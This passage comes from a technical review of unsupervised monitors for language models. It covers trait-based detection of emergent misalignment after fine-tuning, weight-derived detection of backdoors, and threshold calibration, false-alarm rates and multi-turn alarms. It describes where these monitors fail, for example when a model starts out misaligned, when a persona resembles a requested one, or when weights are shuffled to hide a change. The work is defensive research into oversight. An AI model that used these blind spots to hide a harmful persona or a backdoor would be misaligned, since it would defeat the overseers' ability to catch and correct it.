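| SAE features, boosted decision trees | 41.9% | 2.0% | 0.975 |

None of the detectors in these rows is fully unsupervised, because every predictor was trained on labelled misalignment rates. The principal components came from the activation shifts in the four training datasets, so even without labels they reflected examples of bad fine-tuning. The SAE is a weak example of its kind because it had only 256 features, compared with 16,384 in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and because the researchers applied it to averaged activations, which may differ from the individual activations an SAE normally encodes.

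The last row has a high AUROC even though its predictor missed two fifths of the dangerous checkpoints. The SAE features ranked checkpoints almost as well as the seven traits did, but the predicted rates were often below the 6% threshold. A lower threshold, chosen from harmless checkpoints, would probably have caught more of the dangerous checkpoints.

### Large shifts without misalignment

The size of the activation shift also scored well on AUROC, and measuring it requires neither traits nor features. But the harmless checkpoints in this test were easy to recognise. About 156 of the 251 came from fine-tuning on number sequences, which changed the models very little, and many of the rest presumably came from early in training.

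A control experiment provided harder cases. The researchers took a dataset of stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt. They then fine-tuned each model separately on the two versions. At the end of training, the models trained on reckless stories had misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, compared with 0% to 0.5% for those trained on safe stories.

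Fine-tuning on the safe stories moved Llama 72% as far along the seven traits as fine-tuning on the reckless stories did, and Qwen 65% as far. It moved Mistral and Gemma about a third as far. The harmless Llama moved further than the misaligned versions of the other three models, so a single distance threshold for all four could not have separated safe models from dangerous ones. The seven-trait monitor could use both the distance and direction of movement. Across the experiment's 312 checkpoints, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the others.

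Long training runs had a similar effect. When the researchers fine-tuned on 5,000 ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on movement along the main axis of trait change flagged about 69% of the checkpoints, although none was dangerous. They fixed this with an alarm that also uses the number of training steps. It flagged every dangerous checkpoint in the long runs and at most 2.8% of the harmless ones. Adding the step count to the seven traits worked less reliably, and one such version flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints.

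### What the monitor has to know in advance

The seven-trait monitor depends on labelled examples of dangerous fine-tuning, which limits its use for unfamiliar personas. The researchers retrained it without the datasets containing harmful advice, then tested it on those datasets, where it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the reckless sports stories from training, it missed 68%, and it missed every dangerous checkpoint from Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The remaining training datasets contained few or no dangerous checkpoints for those three models.

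Changes to the model or the training method caused problems too. The table gives the results with a random forest.

| Change from the original test | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B, using a monitor fitted to the four smaller models | 0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 14B, using the same monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 14B, after refitting on its own labelled data | 16.4% | 0% |
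| Fine-tuning all weights instead of small adapters | 21.7% | 0% |
| Starting from a model that was already misaligned | 100% | 0% |

The failure on Qwen 14B was partly due to poor calibration. A linear predictor fitted to the smaller models missed 34.5% of Qwen 14B's dangerous checkpoints despite an AUROC of 0.936. The failure in the last row is more basic, because the monitor measures change since the start of fine-tuning. A model that starts with a harmful persona and keeps it therefore looks safe. Refitting did not produce a reliable monitor in that case either.

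Even when it works, the monitor gives little advance warning. Among 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the measured misalignment rate crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Its main advantage is that running 115 prompts through the model and computing seven projections takes much less compute than generating and grading answers at every checkpoint.

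A fixed set of neutral prompts can reveal a persona only if the persona affects ordinary replies. Some evidence suggests that the effects of narrow training do spread to other prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts on training prompts and on evaluation prompts. But a persona that appears only after a trigger word might barely change the average activations on neutral prompts.

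### Reading directions from the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for the change in the weights, so they don't need to guess which prompts will reveal it. If *W*₀ is one of the model's weight matrices before fine-tuning and *W*₁ the same matrix afterwards, an input *a* to that matrix now produces an output that differs by

(*W*₁ − *W*₀) *a* = Δ*W* *a*

Singular value decomposition finds the output directions in which the weight change Δ*W* has the largest effect. For example, suppose Δ*W* multiplies the first of two entries by 3 and the second by 0.1. An input of (1, 0) changes the output by (3, 0), while (0, 1) changes it by only (0, 0.1). The first singular direction is (1, 0), so a monitor would mainly measure activations along it.

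The method applies this to the two matrices in each layer that write the attention and MLP outputs to the residual stream, and keeps the top 20 directions from each. It then runs normal conversations through the fine-tuned model and, for each direction, records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation. If a similarity in a new conversation falls outside its range by more than a small tolerance, the method flags the conversation and widens the range.

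This rule has a bounded false-positive rate. Suppose the monitor has processed *n* − 1 normal conversations and another arrives from the same distribution. Each of the *n* conversations is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction, so the new one has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new high. It has the same chance of setting a new low. With *t* directions, the false-positive rate is at most about 2*t*/*n*. For 1,000 directions and 100,000 conversations, that is 2%. The bound no longer holds if users start talking about something new.

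The main tests used models with planted backdoors and models trained to forget a subject, such as the Harry Potter books. Neither modification is a persona change. In the table, a hit means the method flagged a conversation containing the trigger or the forgotten subject.

| Change made by fine-tuning | Hits | False-positive rate on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors added with small adapters (five models) | 100% in four, 66.7% in one | 0.20% to 0.42% |
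| Backdoors added by fine-tuning all weights (averages for three types) | 93.3% to 100% | 0.56% to 0.60% |
| Backdoors added by reinforcement learning (average of five models) | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Forgotten subjects (three models) | 36.2%, 91.0% and 95.4% | 0.74% to 1.79% |

Zhong and Raghunathan think the rate was 66.7% because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also appeared in the normal conversations. When they retrained that model with rarer trigger words, the rate rose only to 69.7%, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

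On the five models with backdoors from reinforcement learning, the weight-derived directions caught at least 98.7% of the triggered prompts at a false-positive rate below 2%. A score based on the size of the difference between model representations caught between 11.5% and 97.4% at a false-positive rate of 2%. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that most activation-based methods are unsuitable for unknown backdoors because they need examples of the backdoor. Clustering does need them, but Mahalanobis distance needs only normal examples, and it did well on some of the backdoors in Keenan and colleagues' experiments.

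The method requires the model's weights from immediately before fine-tuning, which a developer will have but an outsider may not. Using the final weights alone worked perfectly on some models but performed close to chance on others. Someone hiding a change could also shuffle the order of the model's internal dimensions so that subtracting the weights gives a meaningless result, though the huge apparent weight change would be suspicious.

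### Named traits or weight directions

Monitoring seven named traits is the better choice when the expected change is emergent misalignment. However, it isn't obvious in advance which traits to include, and a poorly chosen list could miss a persona change entirely. The honesty direction alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, but harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness together missed 29%, including every dangerous checkpoint of Llama. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

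Weight-derived directions can reveal traits that nobody listed beforehand, including small parts of a persona such as a fondness for emoji. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, then had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions but for only one or two in the other models. In a follow-up test with 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

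The descriptions can also miss things. One of Llama's directions had Chinese political essays among its most extreme conversations, but the rest of those conversations covered unrelated subjects, so the short description did not mention politics. Someone looking for a flattering or possessive persona would have to read many such descriptions and might still miss it.

When used as an alarm, the weight-based method could also miss a persona that affects every reply, because it takes its normal ranges from the fine-tuned model, which already has the persona. This matters less for a backdoor, since normal conversations rarely contain the trigger. To catch an always-present persona, one could run the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and measure how far the activations move on average along the weight-derived directions, as the trait monitor does with its seven traits.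 Zhong and Raghunathan did not test this.

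## Setting a threshold and counting false alarms

Every detector described so far produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) notes that a rule such as "flag any score above 15" has an unknown false-positive rate, because the distribution of a neural network's scores on normal data generally has no convenient formula and has to be measured.

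### Thresholds from normal data alone

The simplest method is to score a calibration set of normal responses that were not used to fit the detector, then set the threshold at a high quantile of those scores. With 1,000 calibration responses and a target false positive rate of 5%, the detector flags any response that scores above the 50th highest calibration score.

A conformal p-value makes the same comparison for one response at a time:

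*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the size of the calibration set. If 12 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, *p* = 13/1,000 = 0.013. A detector with a target FPR of 5% raises an alarm whenever *p* is at most 0.05.

A normal response has at most a 5% chance of setting off this alarm, because a new normal response is equally likely to take any place among the *n* + 1 scores. Zhong and Raghunathan's bound uses the same ranking argument. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that this guarantee is largely independent of the scoring model. Even random scores would satisfy it, though they would catch only 5% of failures.

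The guarantee holds only while new normal traffic resembles the calibration traffic.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is only an average over the calibration sets one might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that someone with an unlucky set can get too many false alarms for as long as they use it. With 1,000 calibration responses and a 5% target, the actual false alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so it is usually between 3.6% and 6.4%. Bates and colleagues also construct more cautious p-values, whose guarantee holds for a given calibration set with a probability the user chooses, but using them reduces recall somewhat.

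Reusing data is a more serious problem. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* sets its threshold from 200 clean examples with a target FPR of 10%, but its average FPR on four models was between 12.5% and 15.7%. The method leaves each example out when refitting the step that combines the layers, but apparently not when estimating each entry's mean and spread, which would make the calibration scores slightly too low. With 4,096 independent Gaussian entries, a new example's squared distance would be nearly one standard deviation higher on average than a calibration example's, so this could explain the excess false positives.

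*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) fitted thresholds to the scores of a Gaussian mixture's own training data. The false positive rate (FPR) was close to the 1% target on low-dimensional data, but it was 4.1% on 64-dimensional images of handwritten digits. With a target of 0.1%, it was 1.2%. Asadi attributes the excess to the difficulty of estimating densities in many dimensions. A separate calibration set would have corrected the FPR, but not the density model.

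### One million responses a day

A threshold can meet its target and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service produces one million responses a day, and 100 of them are persona failures. Its detector has an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 46%, the same rates as Chen and colleagues' FreqMask-KM on harmful content. Each day it would raise 46 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

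*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about software that looks for computer break-ins. When real cases are rare, the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness. The next table shows how low that rate would have to be, assuming unrealistically that the TPR stays at 46%.

| FPR | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
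|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 46 | 1 in 1,088 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 46 | 1 in 218 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 46 | 1 in 23 |
| 0.005% | 50 | 46 | about half |

A detector with a higher threshold also misses more failures. If normal and failing scores both followed Gaussian distributions with the same spread, a detector with a TPR of 46% at an FPR of 5% would have a TPR of only about 1% at an FPR of 0.005%. At the lower FPR, it would catch one failure and raise about 50 false alarms a day.

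With *n* calibration responses, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so setting a threshold with an FPR low enough for equal numbers of true and false alarms takes about 22,000 responses. Even then, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the true FPR has about a 14% chance of being more than twice the target.

Bates and colleagues discuss controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, when each alarm takes substantial resources to review. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the day's *m* p-values, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most *qk*/*m*, and flags those *k* responses. Here *q* is the permitted share of false alarms. Flagging 92 responses out of a million with *q* = 50% means a cut-off of 0.5 × 92/1,000,000 = 0.000046, which again requires about 22,000 calibration responses. The procedure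 adjusts the number of alarms to the evidence, but it can't make a weak score more informative, and it will often flag nothing if few failures get such small p-values.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is the same whether a service has 100 failures a day or 100,000, so it can't show what share of alarms will be real. It also gives little weight to the low FPRs that matter here. Suppose one detector reaches a TPR of 46% with no false alarms and another reaches it only at an FPR of 1%, which means 10,000 false alarms a day. If their TPRs are equal at every higher FPR, their AUROCs differ by less than 0.005.

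A detector with a higher AUROC can catch fewer failures at a fixed false positive rate (FPR). On Ministral 8B, Chen and colleagues' one-class SVM had an AUROC of 0.829, compared with 0.914 for FreqMask-KM, but it caught slightly more failures at an FPR of 5%.

An evaluation should therefore give the TPR at several low FPRs, the number of normal cases used to measure them, and the expected number of true and false alarms a day at a stated failure rate. The number of normal cases matters because a detector can look perfect in a small test. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) calculates that twelve normal conversations without an alarm show only that the FPR is below 22%, with 95% confidence. By the same formula, showing that the FPR is below 0.005% takes about 60,000 normal responses without an alarm.

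The results should also distinguish between responses and whole conversations, since a long conversation gives the detector many chances to be wrong.

### False alarms add up over a conversation

If a detector has a false-positive rate of 5% per turn and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in twenty normal turns is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) calculates that an industrial monitor that runs every ten seconds, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, produces a false alarm about every three hours.

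Turns in a real conversation are not independent, because they share a user and usually a subject. False alarms will therefore cluster in fewer conversations, and the true share of conversations with at least one false alarm will be between 5% and 64%.

One solution is to calibrate on whole conversations, by taking the highest score in each normal conversation and setting the threshold so that only 5% of these maxima exceed it. This works even if turns are not independent, but new conversations must resemble the calibration conversations, including in length. If turns were independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per twenty-turn conversation would allow only about 0.26% per turn, so the detector would miss more failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a more elaborate version of this method for robots, with a threshold that changes over time, to limit the false-alarm rate per attempt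 at a task.

Waiting for repeated alarms also reduces false positives. With the same twenty independent turns, the chance of at least two false alarms is 26%, and the chance of at least three is 7.5%. But this approach would miss a persona that does its harm in a single reply.

### Averages and cumulative sums

Averaging scores across turns helps when a persona persists. Suppose a failure raises every turn's score by one standard deviation. At a false positive rate of 5%, a single turn's score would detect it 26% of the time, and the average of twenty independent turns would detect it 99.8% of the time. But if the persona appears only in the last four turns, the average would detect it 23% of the time, because the sixteen normal turns dilute the signal.

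*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe version of this problem in probes trained on labelled data to detect cyberattack requests. On very long prompts (the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens), a linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens had an FPR of 0.5% but missed 99.1% of attacks. A version that took the highest value of a running average missed only 1.7% of attacks, but its FPR was 13.6%. On short, ordinary prompts, both had an FPR of about 1%.

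A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a compromise because it accumulates evidence but can forget a long normal period. *SafeDream* (2026) applies it to jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. In general form, the running total after turn *t* is

*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ − *κ*)

where *s*ₜ is the turn's score and *κ* is an allowance subtracted at each turn. In the invented example below, normal scores average 1, *κ* is 1.5 and the alarm goes off when *G* reaches 3.

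| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| *G* | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The alarm goes off at turn 8, although no single score reaches 3. *SafeDream* sets *κ* to the average score in harmless conversations. With that choice, normal turns don't pull the total down on average, so in a long conversation chance alone can push the total over the threshold. A more common choice is halfway between the normal and failing averages, but an unsupervised detector has to guess the failing average.

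*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) restates a classical guarantee for CUSUM that a threshold of log *γ* gives an average of at least *γ* observations before a false alarm. For one false alarm per 10,000 turns, the threshold is 9.2. The million-response service would then have at most about 100 false alarms a day. But if the failure shifts scores by one standard deviation, detecting it takes about 18 turns on average, so the monitor would often miss it in a shorter conversation. The guarantee applies when CUSUM sums log-likelihood ratios, which require a model of what failures look like. Without such a model, the threshold has to be estimated from normal conversations.

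With labelled training data, cumulative sums (CUSUM) can detect failures faster. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) reports that a learned CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the start of a hallucination, counting only the cases it caught. A linear detector that evaluated each token separately took 31 tokens at the same false-alarm rate.

Şenol's results are less encouraging. Three models tracked quantities such as budgets and warehouse stock over 100 turns, and the monitors looked for a drop in the quality of their replies, not for a persona change. In simulations that started at 80% accuracy, accuracy had to fall by about 50 percentage points for a monitor on a single conversation to detect the change within 33 turns at least 80% of the time. Pooling six conversations at each turn reduced the required fall to 20 points, and pooling eighteen reduced it to 10. Pooling can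 reveal a problem across a service, perhaps after a model update, but not which conversation to review.

In the actual dialogues, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within roughly twenty turns, before a monitor could record a baseline. A persona monitor that uses the start of each conversation as its baseline could fail in the same way, since the drift gap in *ContextEcho* was usually present at the earliest checkpoint.

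### Testing a window of responses

A third approach tests whether a window of responses, taken together, still resembles the reference set. Asadi fits a Gaussian mixture to normal data and measures a window's "unexplained mass", the share of its points that lie beyond a given Mahalanobis distance from the center of every mixture component.

A radius of 3 is customary but fails when there are many dimensions. In 64 dimensions, normal points typically lie at a distance of about 8 from the centre of their cloud, so nearly all of them fall outside that radius and count as unexplained. Asadi instead uses the radius that contains 99% of a *d*-dimensional Gaussian, which is about 4.1 in 6 dimensions and 9.7 in 64. The same rule would give about 65.6 for activations with 4,096 entries.

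With this radius, a normal window of 500 points has about 5 unexplained points, with a standard deviation of 2.2. If 10 of the points are anomalies outside every cloud, the count rises to about 15, more than four standard deviations above the normal average.

Asadi tested the statistic on seven datasets with 3 to 64 dimensions, including network traffic, mammograms and handwritten digits, but no language-model activations. The task was to separate clean windows from contaminated ones, with up to 500 points per window. When 10% of points were anomalies, calibrating the radius raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 1.00 on 36-dimensional satellite data and from 0.50 to 0.89 on the 64-dimensional digits. When only 2% were anomalies, the average AUROC was 0.86, compared with at most 0.73 for eight detectors that didn't use the mixture. The window's average negative log-likelihood under the same mixture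 also scored 0.86, so the advantage came mainly from scoring individual points.

Calibrating the radius corrects the number of normal points outside it but doesn't make a small persona shift easier to detect. In the earlier example with 4,096 directions, a shift of 4 raised the chance of exceeding a 1% threshold only to 1.6%. Ten such responses in a window of 500 would add an average of 0.06 points outside the radius.

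Rare failures are also a problem for the test. At 100 failures per million responses, only about one in twenty windows of 500 responses contains any. The test is better suited to detecting a sudden rise in failures, such as when a new jailbreak spreads.

Unexplained mass also can't detect a change in the mix of familiar behaviours. On three datasets, Asadi built windows from only normal points but over-sampled the most common clouds. Unexplained mass had an AUROC between 0.01 and 0.47, while maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares whole distributions, scored at least 0.98. Suppose a model began answering everyone as a pirate, and the mixture already had a cloud for pirate answers that users had requested. Unexplained mass might stay low, but a test that compares distributions could detect the change.

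The conformal p-values in a window all depend on the same calibration set, so an unlucky set makes them all too small at once. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, therefore raises too many false alarms. If a window contains three times as many responses as a large calibration set, the false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

### Using the detector as a first screen

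The detector in the million-response example is too unreliable to justify acting on each alarm, but it narrows the search. Failures make up 0.092% of flagged responses and 0.01% of all responses, so they are about nine times as common in the flagged group. A slower, more accurate check could examine only that group.

*Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases that a first screen forwards:

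forwarded share = *π* · TPR + (1 − *π*) · FPR

where *π* is the share of cases that are real failures. In the fabric test, 8% of images showed defects and the first stage caught them all, but its FPR was 49%. It forwarded 53% of images, and 85% of those were false alarms. The screen for persona failures would forward 5% of responses, almost all of them false alarms, so its FPR determines nearly all of the cost of the second stage.

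Suppose the second stage is a language model that reads the flagged responses, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%. If its errors are independent of the detector's, it would flag about 41 real failures and 50 false alarms a day. Using it to read every response would find 90 failures but produce 1,000 false alarms and take about twenty times as much compute. But the errors may not be independent, since both stages could wrongly flag an odd but harmless reply. If the second stage were functional attribution, as Keenan and colleagues suggest, checking the flagged responses of an 8-billion-parameter model would keep about 15 GPUs running all day.

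Developers already use this arrangement with labelled probes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence whose production version uses a linear probe as its first stage. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, sending Flash about 8% of queries, and got a lower error than with either alone, though the uncertainty was large. When choosing thresholds, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

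Both that system and the one in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) forward cases with middling scores and rely on the probe alone when scores are very high or very low. A persona detector trained without labels can't do this safely, because a very high score may only mean that the request is very unusual. It should forward every case above the threshold.

### Review cost and privacy

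Reviewing all 50,041 alarms at two minutes each would take about 208 full-time reviewers, and each would read for about 36 hours to find one real failure. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* warns that frequent false positives cause alert fatigue and erode trust in a system. A reviewer who has dismissed a thousand alarms may well dismiss the next one too. In computer security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and it proposes rules for how long to wait before responding.

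Even much better classifiers leave many cases to review at this scale. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a jailbreak defence trained on labelled data raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. At a million conversations a day, that increase would mean 3,800 extra refusals daily.

A false alarm from a persona monitor can also lead to a stranger reading a private conversation. Lu and colleagues found that replies moved away from the Assistant persona after users disclosed strong emotion, so a detector sensitive to this movement would disproportionately flag intimate conversations. An automated second stage would reduce the number of conversations that people read from about 50,000 a day to about 90.

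Calibration also raises a privacy problem, because it works best with real traffic. Kramár and colleagues removed personally identifying information from their user traffic datasets. This is easier for coding questions than for a conversation about someone's marriage, where the story itself may identify the user and a reviewer may need the details to judge whether the model behaved well.

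## Telling harmless novelty from failure

Calibration limits false alarms only while new conversations resemble the ones used to set the threshold. When users bring something new, harmless replies can score as high as failures. An answer in Swahili, a pirate voice the user requested, and a hostile persona may all be far from the reference set, and a reviewer can't tell from their scores which one to worry about.

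A better anomaly score fitted to the same data would not separate harmless novelty from failure, because the normal replies don't contain the information needed to distinguish the two. Suppose a bank and a storytelling app use the same model and have recorded the same normal replies, none of them in a pirate's voice. Any detector fitted to those replies will give a pirate reply the same score for both companies. The storytelling app wants pirate replies and the bank doesn't, so any single threshold will be wrong for one of them.

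*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that detectors based on a model's features wrongly treat a large distance in feature space as a sign that an input comes from outside the training distribution. It also argues that larger models, more data and outlier exposure (training on examples of unusual inputs) don't remove the error, and that density models have limits of their own. A persona detector therefore depends on two inferences, first that a distant activation is unfamiliar and then that the unfamiliar persona is harmful. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliarity would not establish that the persona is harmful.

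A coding assistant that should never discuss anything but code can safely treat all novelty as failure, but a general-purpose chatbot can't. Chen and colleagues note that some developers treat any input outside a system's intended domain as unsafe, even if it is harmless in itself. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly proposed using one detector to reject both strange and harmful requests.

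Extra information can come from labelled examples, assumptions about which directions in activation space matter, a record of what the user or operator asked for, or a broader sample of normal replies. Most of these reduce false alarms by making the detector ignore some kinds of novelty, so it will also miss failures that resemble them.

### Two harmless domains absent from training

Chen and colleagues measured how badly harmless novelty affects an unsupervised detector of harmful content. They fitted FreqMask-KM, the simpler of their two sparse-feature detectors, to their usual safe data and tested it on two harmless datasets that weren't part of it. They used 10,042 examples from HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can finish a short passage sensibly, and 43,835 examples from HH-RLHF-helpful, in which people ask an assistant for help.

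At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples, the detector flagged 12.3% of the new harmless inputs on gpt-oss 20B and 15.5% on LLaMA3 8B. On the other four models it flagged between 62.2% and 92.0%.

Requests for help are ordinary, but one team's detector treated those in HH-RLHF-helpful as anomalies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which comes from the same project as that dataset, used its helpfulness data as the normal examples for its own detector.

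The researchers then calculated the AUROC with all the harmless inputs, familiar and new, as negatives. It was between 0.265 and 0.750, compared with 0.762 to 0.937 in the main experiment, where all the harmless examples were familiar. On three models it was below 0.5, so a random failure usually scored lower than a random harmless input. The AUROC of 0.265 was on Qwen2 1.5B, where the harmless input scored higher in about 73% of such pairs. A reviewer who started with the highest scores would probably find fewer failures than one who picked conversations at random.

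Reversing the score would raise that AUROC to 0.735, but the detector would then flag the most ordinary replies first. On familiar data, its AUROC would fall from 0.762 to 0.238.

The test contained an unusually large share of novel examples, with about 54,000 from the two new domains and only about 41,000 familiar safe examples held out from fitting. A real service would normally see a smaller share, but the false alarms could still be a burden. If 1% of a million normal replies a day came from domains like these, the detector on Qwen2 would flag about 9,200 of those 10,000 replies.

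### Rescaling the scores in each cluster

FreqMask-KM assigns each reply to the nearest cluster of safe replies, and Chen and colleagues found that harmful replies and new harmless ones mostly fall in different clusters. Each of the six models had 50 to 200 clusters. Half of the harmful replies fell in two to nine of them, and half of the new harmless replies fell in one to three. These two groups of clusters did not overlap on any model.

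Their repair gives each cluster *k* its own scale:

*adjusted score* = *a*ₖ · *score* + *b*ₖ

Using the same positive *a* and the same *b* for every cluster would leave the ranking unchanged, so the benefit comes only from differences between clusters. The researchers fitted these values to labelled examples by logistic regression, which converts the adjusted score into a probability of harm. For clusters with few labels, the values stay close to those fitted to all the labels together. *a*ₖ can be negative, which reverses the ranking in clusters where harmful replies lie closer to the centre than safe ones.

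In the invented example below, *a* is 1 in both clusters. The repair subtracts 5 from scores in the fiction cluster and adds 2 to those in the consoling cluster.

| Reply | Cluster | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short story | fiction | 3 | −2 |
| Pirate story, as requested | fiction | 9 | 4 |
| Ordinary comfort | consoling | 3 | 5 |
| Possessive comfort | consoling | 7 | 9 |
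| Story that turns into threats against the user | fiction | 11 | 6 |

With a threshold of 8, the original score flags the pirate story and misses the possessive comfort. The adjusted score correctly flags the possessive comfort and not the pirate story, but it no longer flags the threats, because the adjustment lowers every score in the fiction cluster.

For the real repair, the researchers labelled 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, and used half of the familiar safe examples. The table shows FreqMask-KM's results before and after the repair, with both percentages measured at a threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe examples.

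| Model | New harmless inputs flagged | AUROC | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92.0% → 0.2% | 0.265 → 0.986 | 0.0% → 97.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 73.0% → 1.2% | 0.522 → 0.973 | 5.1% → 84.0% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 15.5% → 1.5% | 0.712 → 0.978 | 13.7% → 91.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% → 0.3% | 0.386 → 0.985 | 0.0% → 97.8% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 12.3% → 4.1% | 0.750 → 0.969 | 29.5% → 77.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.2% → 2.6% | 0.454 → 0.962 | 0.4% → 68.1% |

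The last column is hard to interpret because, before the repair, the detector caught far fewer failures here than in the main experiment, where it caught 42.9% on Qwen3 8B at the same false-positive rate. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may be partly because the main experiment averaged three categories of harm, while this one pooled them.

The repaired detector is also no longer unsupervised. The repair used one per cent of about 314,000 harmful examples per model, or about 3,100 labelled failures. Using only about ten labelled failures still helped, with an AUROC between 0.730 and 0.892. Chen and colleagues argue that developers can realistically obtain a small sample of each kind. That is reasonable for known harms, but nobody can label examples of a persona that hasn't appeared yet.

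The test was also easier than real use because the harmless labels and harmless test cases came from the same two domains. The researchers calibrated on 1% of HellaSwag and tested on the other 99%. The result doesn't show that the repair would prevent false alarms on a third domain, such as Swahili or role-play. A stricter test would calibrate on one domain and count false alarms on the other.

The repair may also work less well for personas than for harmful content. HellaSwag passages and toxic messages differ in subject and format, which could be why they fall in different clusters. A possessive reply to a lonely user would probably share a cluster with a kind one, so raising or lowering the whole cluster wouldn't separate them. The score would have to distinguish them within the cluster, and Chen and colleagues found that its ability to do this ranged from near-perfect to none.

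### Scoring only in persona space

Measuring activations only along the directions in which personas differ removes much of the variation caused by topic and needs no labelled failures. A question about an unfamiliar subject should then not trigger an alarm if the Assistant answers in its usual manner. An unfamiliar language may still trigger one, since Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen's default replies in other languages had low projections on the English axis.

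Persona space doesn't separate harmless characters from harmful ones, as the angel and demon examples showed. Lu and colleagues also compared the Assistant Axis with the directions for 240 character traits. In Qwen 3 32B, the traits at the Assistant end included *transparent*, *grounded* and *flexible*, and those at the other end included *enigmatic*, *subversive* and *dramatic*. A pirate is likely to be dramatic and a hostile persona is likely to be subversive, so both would lower the projection onto the axis.

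The method also misses failures that barely change activations along the measured directions. These could include polished flattery and insecure code delivered in the Assistant's usual tone.

### Conditioning on the requested persona

Whether a reply in a pirate's voice is a failure depends mostly on whether someone asked for it. A detector can account for this by comparing each reply with normal replies to similar persona requests, instead of with all normal replies.

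1. Identify the requested persona from the operator's system prompt or the user's messages. If there is no request, use the default Assistant.
2. Find a reference set for that persona. If no recorded replies exist, generate some by telling the model to play the character and asking it ordinary questions.
3. Score the new reply by its distance from that reference set.

Lu and colleagues produced their role vectors in much the same way. They did not use the vectors as the centres of such reference sets, but one could. A pirate reply would then look normal if the user asked for a pirate, but not if the user asked for tax advice.

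Conditioning on the requested persona makes failures that resemble it harder to detect. Suppose Assistant replies have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 along a persona direction. An operator asks for an affectionate companion, whose replies have a mean of 6 and the same standard deviation, and the model becomes possessive, which shifts the mean to 8. The possessive replies are on average 8 standard deviations from the Assistant's mean, so a threshold that flags 1% of normal Assistant replies would catch nearly all of them. But they are only 2 standard deviations from the companion's mean, so a threshold that flags 1% of normal companion replies would catch 37%, even though companion apps are where possessiveness is most likely to do harm.

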